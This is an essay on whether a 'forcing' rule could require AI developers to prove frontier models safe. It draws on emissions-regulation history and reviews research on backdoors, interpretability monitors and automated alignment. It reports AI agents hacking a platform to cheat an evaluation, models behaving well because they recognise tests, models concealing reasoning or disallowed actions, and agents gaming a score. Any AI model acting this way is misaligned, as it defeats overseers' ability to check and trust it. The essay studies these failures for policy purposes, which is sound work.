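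Of the reasons the mandate failed, the most important for AI is that the deadline was too early for the state of the technology. In 2007 biofuel researchers could name the three steps from plant matter to ethanol and carry them out in a laboratory. Companies with the right expertise then built full-size plants with large federal subsidies, but they still did not produce much fuel. AI developers cannot yet list the equivalent steps for showing that a highly capable model will not cause a catastrophe. Putting the duty on the right firms would avoid the mistake that Williams identified, but those firms would still lack a method for showing that their models are safe.

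## Whether a research path to AI safety assurance exists

A court upheld the EPA's diesel soot limit partly because the agency could name the engineering work still to be done. To meet the same test, an AI regulator would have to answer any theoretical objections to safety assurance, name the major steps that remain, and give plausible reasons to expect those steps to be completed in time.

Researchers are working on at least five routes to AI safety assurance. They can argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, test its behaviour, read its internal workings, prove mathematically that it is safe, or have AI systems do the safety research. The routes differ greatly in how much of the remaining work anyone can describe.

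### Theoretical objections

The oldest objection comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any given program would ever launch a cyberattack. Take a harmless program P, and write a new program that runs P to the end and then launches an attack. The new program attacks if and only if P stops, so the checker would also determine whether P stops, which Turing proved impossible in general. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or all lack.

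Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but a developer has to check only one model and can choose a design that makes checking easier. A regulator can also refuse any model that its checker cannot reach a verdict on. If a language model's input and output are limited in length, someone could in principle test it on every possible input. But a model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10<sup>5000</sup> possible inputs, which is far too many to test. Anyone who wants assurance therefore has to reason about how the model works.

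*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents a more troubling result from cryptography. It shows how a malicious developer could hide a backdoor in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Anyone with a secret key could then change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester with realistic computing power could not find any input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. For one simple type of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has the complete model and its training data.

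This would matter to a regulator that suspects a developer of cheating the way Volkswagen did. It is less relevant to honest developers, because the backdoor is built deliberately with cryptography, and the proof does not show that ordinary training would produce one.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, faces a separate objection. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) shows that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment with a similar flaw, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for running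 many statistical tests at once.

More than one explanation may also fit the same measurements equally well. Méloux and colleagues think better statistics can address these problems. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

None of these results rules out that a developer could justify confidence in a particular model. A regulator could probably answer the theoretical objections, so naming the steps is the harder part of the court test.

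### Models too weak to do serious harm

Nobody needs to know how a model would behave if it is incapable of causing a catastrophe even when it tries. The example safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies on this argument, which requires no new science. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and more research cannot restore it.

The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous is already failing for frontier models in some areas. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026 and found it "highly capable" across biology benchmarks (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation (Goodfire, *Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). A developer can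 still argue that a smaller model is too weak, or that a frontier model lacks a particular ability.

Once a model is capable enough, the developer has to rely on safeguards, and it seems that engineering can improve safeguards against misuse. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused throughout, but when the testers switched off the separate programs that screen for biological misuse, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in that test, and released the model on 17 November.

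Anthropic has also set and met a target of this kind. In February 2026 it gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes this as a research problem for which the company had "a technical path in mind" and moderate confidence of success. The company finished in October, almost three months early. Like the exhaust limits, the goal had a measurement, a path and a date, but it concerned safeguards against people who misuse a model, so meeting it provides no assurance about what a model might do on its own initiative.

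### Testing behaviour

The most direct way to study what a model does on its own initiative is to put it in many situations and watch. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage.

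Running more trials cannot show that a clean result like this holds in situations unlike the tests. In a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI acknowledged that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Some models also behave differently because they recognise a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. But the model had become much better at recognising evaluations, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in its internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern while the model ran, the rate of misaligned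 behaviour rose to about 8%.

Even the 8% is not a reliable estimate of behaviour in real use, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem. The researchers had to look inside the model to learn that it behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

### Reading a model's internal workings

A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. If researchers could read these reliably, they might learn why a model behaves well. A model that refuses to help with a weapon because it has recognised a test may behave differently outside the test. Researchers would have better grounds to expect the same refusal in real use if the model's reason for refusing also applied there. Interpretability could therefore supply the kind of causal theory that Stanovsky and colleagues say AI testing lacks.

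The field's most ambitious aim was to work out a network's complete mechanism, part by part, but two leading teams have moved away from it. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems it could solve more directly. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

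Lindsey's scientific reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The practical reason is that Anthropic needs to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by models and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Reading the reasoning a model writes out is the easiest way to monitor it, but this may also be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

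According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity into text is the approach that is proving tractable. Anthropic now bases monitors that it runs on models in use on tools that do this, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about what the model was processing. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did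 not say so.

This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. The two copies could in principle learn wording that helps the second copy rebuild the activation but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings with other methods, which supports those findings, but it would be hard to confirm every description in a continuous monitor this way.

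Simpler tools work for narrower purposes. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a signal inside a model that accompanies reward hacking, in which the model games a task's scoring instead of doing the task as intended. It built probes, small detectors that read the signal while the model runs. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) is more cautious about monitoring in general, warning that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

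Neel Nanda, of the DeepMind team, is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but says that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in *Whatever the Odds*, Henry, 2026). When a tool finds no misalignment, it may simply have missed it. For such a result to provide assurance, researchers would need to know that their tools capture everything relevant. Nobody has shown how to establish this, though a complete account of how the model works would have done so.

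Some researchers think the complete account is still within reach. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire, argues that the field gave up on individual neurons too early. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the last-layer neurons in an old image-recognition network. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of them are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. He adds, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If this holds up, it would remove a major obstacle, but researchers would still have to work out how billions of understandable parts combine to produce a decision.

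Developers might make a similar change of priorities in response to a forcing rule. Anthropic's team chose research that could produce useful results within 18 months because it had urgent problems. A company facing a legal deadline would have even more reason to do so. The rule might therefore lead to better monitors but less of the basic research that could allow a clean reading to serve as assurance.

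### Mathematical proof

A proof covers every case, so it would avoid the problem of untested situations. Engineers already use a method called formal verification to prove that some ordinary programs meet a precise specification. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists research on how language models are making formal verification feasible at a much larger scale.

That is useful for the software around a model. For instance, a developer might prove that an agent can reach the internet only through one monitored channel, assuming the hardware works as described.

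Proving that the model itself is safe requires a specification of safety, which is missing. "The model never helps anyone build a biological weapon" is clear enough as an instruction, but it has no mathematical definition. The same advice about growing bacteria may help a brewer or a terrorist, so whether it does harm depends on people and events outside the computer. A proof would need a precise description of those people and events, and its guarantee would be only as reliable as that description. AI systems that are better at writing proofs will not remove this obstacle, because the difficulty is in deciding what to prove.

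### AI systems as safety researchers

The remaining route is to have AI systems find the steps that people cannot yet list. Anthropic tested a limited version of this idea in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known problems, each of which already had public benchmarks:

| Failure | Behaviour that the benchmarks penalised |
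|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request disguised to get past safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Following an instruction hidden in data or in a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Acting covertly or harmfully to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Stating something under pressure that the model knows to be false |
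| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source does not support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect the content |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information inappropriately |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance |

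Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their results before trying again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

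(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method therefore scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The program also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also beat the original models on ten other benchmarks that the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

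Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts. A larger limitation for assurance is that the methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two runs on sycophancy, the complete system achieved only 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

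A second experiment came closer to how a developer might use the method. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the model's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scores 72%.

The agents also cheated sometimes. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, most of them because an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. The study reported none of the 39 among its methods. The cheating was easy to define because the experiment had fixed rules and a score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to improve against where a failure has no benchmark.

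### Judging research without a score

Much safety research has no benchmark, and somebody has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make that decision. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety experiments, and experienced researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores and strong confidence from the raters. A model had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers had preferred.

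The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the best score is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The sample is too small to compare models reliably, but the results don't clearly show that models with greater general ability are better at this kind of judgement.

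Human judgement is also an uncertain standard. Before their discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, and the 77% applies to the clearest cases. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 already scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. But a model that matched the researchers' judgements perfectly would have learned which proposals they prefer, and those may not be the ones that would work.

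*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem is central to automated safety research. Some research tasks, such as writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, but others, such as deciding what the experiment implies about a more capable model, do not. Human judgement is systematically wrong on some of these less clear tasks, and training an AI on human approval will teach it to make errors that people do not notice. The result could be a convincing but false safety assessment, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work.

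Combining the evidence is one such task. Suppose that ten studies each find a reassuring result that is twice as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, and that the model seemed equally likely to be safe or dangerous beforehand. If the studies are independent, the odds that the model is safe become 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, to 1, so the chance that it is dangerous is about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a dangerous model would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. The odds of danger to safety are then:

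0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

The chance of danger is therefore about 9%, roughly 90 times higher than before. A thousand more studies based on the same theory would barely reduce it. These figures are invented to illustrate why the independence of research matters more than the amount. AI researchers with the same training are likely to share more assumptions than human researchers do.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could train AI systems on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that they cannot, but this needs a reliable theory of when skills carry over. They could also break a hard judgement into smaller questions that people can answer, an approach called scalable oversight. This needs a way to combine the answers when their errors are related, which existing methods lack.

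So far, automation has helped mainly where a metric already exists. The methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment also worked on benchmarks that the agents had not seen, but the improvement did not carry over when the agents trained against only one benchmark. AI systems can also write code and run experiments for research that has no overall metric, and they might help to create new metrics. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Somebody would still have to notice the failure and judge whether the test captured it.

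### Reasons to expect the missing steps in time

Optimists can point to how quickly research is progressing. Chen and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that automated alignment training could become practical in the near term, at least for well-understood failures. Henry reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at a 2026 lecture in Toronto that "we still have a good chance of managing the risks".

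Pessimists doubt that current methods are the right kind. Nanda does not expect any current research path, including interpretability, to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He still thinks that helping with earlier systems would justify the investment. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, writing that large parts of the field are "not even aspiring" to work that could solve misalignment.

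These views conflict less than they seem to. The optimistic evidence is about failures people can already recognise in models they can still check, while the pessimists are concerned with assurance for models whose work people may be unable to judge. A regulator could accept both views and conclude that progress on the first problem is a poor guide to when the second will be solved.

CFC substitutes may be the better comparison. Researchers had a list of candidates and established ways to test each one, so they could find out that a refrigerant was toxic before anyone put it in a refrigerator. AI safety researchers now have a list of candidate routes to assurance, which is a reason for some hope, but they have no established way to tell whether a route has succeeded for a highly capable model in situations nobody has tested.

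That kind of assurance still depends on unanswered research questions: when good behaviour carries over, how to know that a reading of a model's internals is complete, how to define safety precisely, and how to combine evidence whose errors are related. Naming these questions is useful, but it does not meet the court's second requirement, because nobody can list the steps that would answer them.

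## Who would do the inventing

The technology needed to meet a forcing rule sometimes comes from firms that the rule does not bind. Dexter concludes that companies outside the car industry developed the core technology of the catalytic converter, even though General Motors and Ford also spent heavily on it. These suppliers gained from strict exhaust limits, so they had a reason to do the research and to tell the EPA how well it was going.

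### The converter companies

In the early 1960s Engelhard, a New Jersey company with long experience in precious metals, worked on a platinum catalyst to cut carbon monoxide from forklift trucks in mines and warehouses. Its researcher Carl Keith hoped to use the idea in cars, according to Invention & Technology's *Doing The Impossible*, but leaded gasoline ruined a test converter after 12,000 miles. Engelhard's main customers were oil companies, so it did not want to push hard for a change of fuel. In February 1970, when President Nixon announced an early version of the new exhaust limits, Engelhard put a team of 33 people on the problem.

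Corning, a glass and ceramics maker, had never worked on catalysts. The company usually took about 17 years to bring a complex product from basic research to mass production, but under the law it had only two or three. One of its engineers, Rodney Bagley, worked out how to squeeze soft ceramic through a slotted die into a honeycomb with hundreds of channels per square inch. Engelhard coated the channels with platinum. Corning began building a factory before it had a product to make there. First-year sales exceeded $100 million.

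The suppliers needed help from the carmakers. Ford lent Engelhard a test track, for example, and the test programme grew to 400 cars. But a supplier could spread its costs over several customers. Engelhard eventually supplied Ford, General Motors and six foreign carmakers.

Engelhard also contradicted its customers in public. At the EPA's hearings in spring 1972, the carmakers said the technology for the 1975 limits was not available for mass production. Engelhard said its converter had met the limits for 25,000 miles on the road and that it saw no reason the device could not last the required 50,000. Ford objected that the test had used completely lead-free fuel and a special oil, which drivers would not be able to buy in 1975. Later that year Engelhard announced a full 50,000-mile run. Ford repeated its objections and added that Engelhard had not followed the EPA's driving cycle exactly.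 These were reasonable criticisms of the test, but by then Ford had contracted to buy up to 60% of its converters from Engelhard.

Contradicting a customer was risky. Engelhard officials told the EPA that Chrysler had punished the company by switching to a competitor, Universal Oil Products. Chrysler said it had switched for economic reasons. Dexter thinks Engelhard could risk speaking out because it was large, profitable in other markets and had no other car business to lose.

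Suppliers had already failed once to sell converters. In California in 1964, carmakers passed over four suppliers' devices, three of them converters, and used their own methods to meet the state's standard. Of those methods, only Chrysler's was cheaper than the suppliers' devices. A working product at a competitive price was not enough to win sales while carmakers could comply without it.

Of the carmakers, Honda came closest to meeting the stricter limits of 1970 without suppliers. Its engine, which the EPA certified in December 1972, burned fuel so completely that it needed no catalytic converter. Ford and Chrysler bought licences to make the engine, which weakened their case when they asked Congress in 1973 to freeze the limits for several years. General Motors weakened their case further by testifying that converters were ready for its 1975 cars. By one estimate, GM had spent about $215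 million developing them, and it needed to earn the money back.

### Pressure on European suppliers

We can't learn from the converter's history what the suppliers would have done without the law. Gessner (2025) gets closer to an answer in *Shifting Gears* by comparing car suppliers that faced different amounts of pressure. The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars to 130 grams per kilometre from 2015 and 95 from 2020. Gessner measures the pressure on a carmaker as the gap between its average and the 2020 limit, as a percentage of that limit. A supplier's exposure is the average pressure on the carmakers it sells to, weighted by the number of cars that use its parts.

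A simple comparison of pressure and invention would mislead. A carmaker that launches an electric car lowers its average emissions and also buys from suppliers of electric parts, so less pressure would appear to lead to more invention. Gessner avoids this problem by using the Volkswagen scandal. Diesel cars generally emitted less carbon dioxide than gasoline cars of the same weight, so many carmakers relied on them to meet the limit. After the scandal, diesel's share of the European market fell from more than half to 34% by 2019.

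Suppose a carmaker's diesels average 110 grams and its other cars 130. If half its sales are diesels, its average is 120 grams, about 26% above the 2020 limit. If the diesel share drops to 34%, the average rises to about 123 grams, or 30% above the limit, even though the cars haven't changed. Suppliers had not chosen their customers with the scandal in mind, so the extra pressure on them was almost accidental.

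Among 339 suppliers, each additional percentage point of pressure led to 11.2% more patent applications for electric and other low-emission technology in the following year, or about 1.3 more for the average supplier. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2% to 20%. Gessner notes that applying the estimate to the whole change from 130 to 95 grams would imply a 412% increase, which seems too large. Carmakers under more pressure were also more likely to buy from suppliers that held patents, but no more likely to buy from those that held none.

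This is good evidence that pressure on regulated firms reaches their suppliers. However, the increase came from suppliers that already had relevant patents, and electric cars were already on sale. A forcing rule for AI might likewise reach companies that already know something about safety assurance, but the European evidence gives little reason to expect it to create such companies.

### Why a carmaker might hide progress

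Suppliers gain when a standard gets stricter, whereas carmakers usually lose. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) models the result as a game between the car industry and a regulator that cannot commit to a standard in advance. The regulator does not know how much the industry could achieve. It can keep the standard strict if research goes well, but will relax it if research goes badly, to avoid imposing a very expensive rule. The industry therefore has a reason to do too little research.

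Yao treated the carmakers as a single decision-maker. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, models them as competitors. The regulator announces a standard, each firm decides how much research to do, the regulator sees the results and adjusts the standard, and the firms then compete for customers. A firm that has done more research than its rivals may want a stricter standard, because it will raise its rivals' costs more than its own.

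The hypothetical figures below, in millions of dollars, show how the two incentives combine. The last column adds a supplier, which Puller's model does not include.

| | Carmakers deciding together | One carmaker ahead of its rivals | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper compliance, or sales, under the present standard | +150 | +150 | +150 |
| Effect of the stricter standard that follows | −120 | −120 | +120 |
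| Business won from rivals with higher costs | 0 | +90 | 0 |
| Cost of research | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Net gain | −70 | +20 | +170 |

Puller gives examples of firms in the position described in the second column. Whirlpool invested in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger efficiency rules. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs ahead of schedule, which some analysts read as an attempt to speed up regulation and hurt competitors that had no substitute.

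An agreement not to compete would move carmakers from the second column to the first. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging such an agreement, which it said extended to buying patents on pollution controls. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approving the settlement, records that a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment. The carmakers admitted nothing and made clear that they would not settle otherwise. The settlement is therefore weak evidence that they colluded, though they had a motive.

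The settlement's terms addressed that motive. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), they barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls or conspiring to present a united front to regulators. Within four years General Motors was contradicting Ford and Chrysler before Congress, although its investment in converters may explain that better than the settlement does.

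AI developers could face the same incentives. A developer that invents a more demanding safety test may find that the regulator makes it compulsory. Under a rule like Miotti's, a developer can't build its system without evidence of safety, so it has less room to hide progress, but it could still hold back anything beyond the minimum. Cooperation is also harder to judge than it was for cars. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that sharing safety research could save developers effort but might break antitrust law, and suggests a third party as a go-between. Developers could also use the meetings where they share research to agree on which requirements to call impossible.

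### Who supplies AI safety now

Most people with full access to a frontier model work for its developer. Like a carmaker's engineers, they have an employer that bears the cost if their success leads to a stricter rule.

Independent evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. SecureBio had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its first report. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI paid for the processing. By contrast, the West Virginia engineers who tested Volkswagen's cars did not need the company's permission.

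Academic groups have even less access. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) contrasts frontier models with cars and medical devices, which researchers can buy, take apart and test. Universities cannot reproduce the largest models or how companies train them, and much of what outsiders know comes from what the companies choose to disclose.

Interpretability companies such as Goodfire are closer to Engelhard than evaluators are, because they make tools that could help a developer comply. Engelhard sold a device, and the EPA measured whether it worked. An evaluator sells the measurement, so it gains from rules that require more testing, but not necessarily from rules that are harder to pass. If developers choose their own evaluators, a strict one may lose clients to a lenient one, much as Engelhard said it lost Chrysler.

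### Three ways to bring in outsiders

California has begun to organise this market. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria. A company cannot control the organisation that assesses it, but it may pay that organisation at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors.

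The ban on payment by result removes the crudest conflict of interest, but a developer can still hire a different auditor next time. The law also provides for qualified auditors but does not require developers to use them. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court can consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive. Ball's proposal gives developers a stronger reason to take part, because those approved by a private certifier would be protected from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. Several certifiers would compete for developers' business, however, and Ball includes safeguards against them lowering their standards to win it.

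California's auditors could still help win a stricter rule. Once they have staff and methods, they will profit if the legislature makes audits compulsory, and they can testify that audits are feasible. They would be less able to testify that a developer can make its model safe, which is the kind of evidence Engelhard gave about cars.

Another possibility is to embed evaluators in AI companies, where they could watch a model's training and see what the safety team has achieved. This would address the problem in Yao's model, in which the regulator does not know what the industry can do. It would not remove companies' incentive to do less research, which Puller finds even when the regulator knows everything. Embedded evaluators would also have no product that a stricter standard would make more valuable. If the host company paid them, they would depend on it for both access and income, so a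 regulator that wanted candid reports would do better to pay them itself.

In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose requiring developers to publish a small "analog" model for outsiders to study within one to three months of deploying a frontier model. The analog would be trained on the same data as the large model, taught to imitate it, and have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

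The proposal depends on discoveries made in small models carrying over to large ones. In one experiment, researchers found an adjustment to a small model's activations that disabled a planted backdoor. They translated the adjustment for two larger models, where it reduced the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to less than 5%. A second experiment transferred adjustments from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The larger model in these tests was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. A small model may also lack the abilities that make the large one hard to assess, such as recognising when it is being tested. Because the analog comes out after the frontier model it imitates, it could help to assess the next frontier model but not that one.

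The proposal's authors all work at Martian, an AI company, and one of them led the first experiment. Their evidence deserves the same scrutiny that Ford gave Engelhard's. Analogs would let more companies and universities develop safety tools. But those tools would need buyers, and the proposal does not require developers to use them.

### What outsiders can add to a model

A carmaker could buy a catalytic converter from a supplier and bolt it under the car, but alignment may depend on training that only the developer controls. Ball lists alignment research, resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit use among the tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility.

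This contrast somewhat exaggerates how easy converters were to add. A three-way converter works well only if the engine mixes air and fuel in a ratio close to 14.5 to 1. Volvo maintained that ratio with an oxygen sensor and electronically controlled fuel injection, both from the German supplier Bosch, and used a catalyst from Engelhard. Volvo and its suppliers had to design the system together. Zhu (2009), in *Technological-Forcing Regulation and Strategic Inter-Firm Relation*, found that Japanese carmakers expanded their in-house development of components when the technology was unfamiliar to them. Lee and colleagues found that carmakers in the United States also gradually took over from suppliers as the main innovators.

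Some AI safeguards are also separate from the model. For example, a program that screens requests for biological misuse runs alongside the model, and one company could sell similar programs to several developers. A forcing rule for such safeguards could create suppliers much like Engelhard. Monitors that read a model's activations are harder for outside companies to supply because the developer has to give them access to the model's internals. Changing what the model tends to do generally means changing its training. Outsiders can invent a training method on open models and publish it, but every developer could then use it for free, so the inventors would probably need grants instead of customers.

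Honda's engine is therefore a closer parallel to alignment than Engelhard's converter. Honda solved the problem in the design of the engine itself, so no supplier could have added the solution afterwards. Ford and Chrysler had licences for the design, but by 1978 only Honda was using it in its cars. The design also could not meet the strictest nitrogen oxide limits without additional devices. If alignment works the same way, a forcing rule would depend on some developer finding a method and expecting to gain more from using it to compete with rivals than from hiding it from the regulator.

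## A fixed standard for fast-changing AI

Engelhard and Honda could spend years on car exhaust because the problem barely changed while they worked. A 1975 car had much the same kind of gasoline engine as a 1970 car and gave off the same three pollutants, so a catalyst that worked on one year's models was a good start on the next year's. The EPA tested prototypes and issued a certificate that covered every car built to the same design in that model year. A carmaker that left the design alone could also expect much the same test result the following year.

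AI developers would have to meet a standard for a technology that changes much faster. By a five-year deadline, their models would probably have abilities that no model had when legislators wrote the rule.

### How fast AI is changing

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives models the same tasks. It then estimates the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this "time horizon" describes how hard the tasks are, and models usually finish them several times faster than people do.

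In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, which it rounds to seven months. A five-year deadline leaves room for 60/7, or about 8.6, such doublings:

2<sup>60/7</sup> ≈ 380

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about 5 hours and 20 minutes. Multiplying that by 380 gives about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. Growth has been faster in recent years, and over five years a small change in the doubling time makes a large difference:

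| Period | Doubling time | Growth in task length over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, rounded | 7 months | 380 times |
| 2019–2025, unrounded | 196 days | 640 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16,000 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.5 million times |

The last row implies a time horizon of about 4,000 working years, which is hard to take seriously as a forecast. But the spread shows how little a legislator could know about the models a five-year deadline would cover.

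The growth rate is more certain than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons. Performance in real work may also be much lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's figures with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap is growing. If Naam is right, models are changing more slowly in practice than the table suggests. But even a fortyfold gap is little more than five doublings, or about three years at the seven-month rate.

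Mathematics tests show a similar pace. When the research group Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problem set, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, and Epoch wrote that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Epoch had meanwhile corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, so the first and last scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot account for most of the rise.

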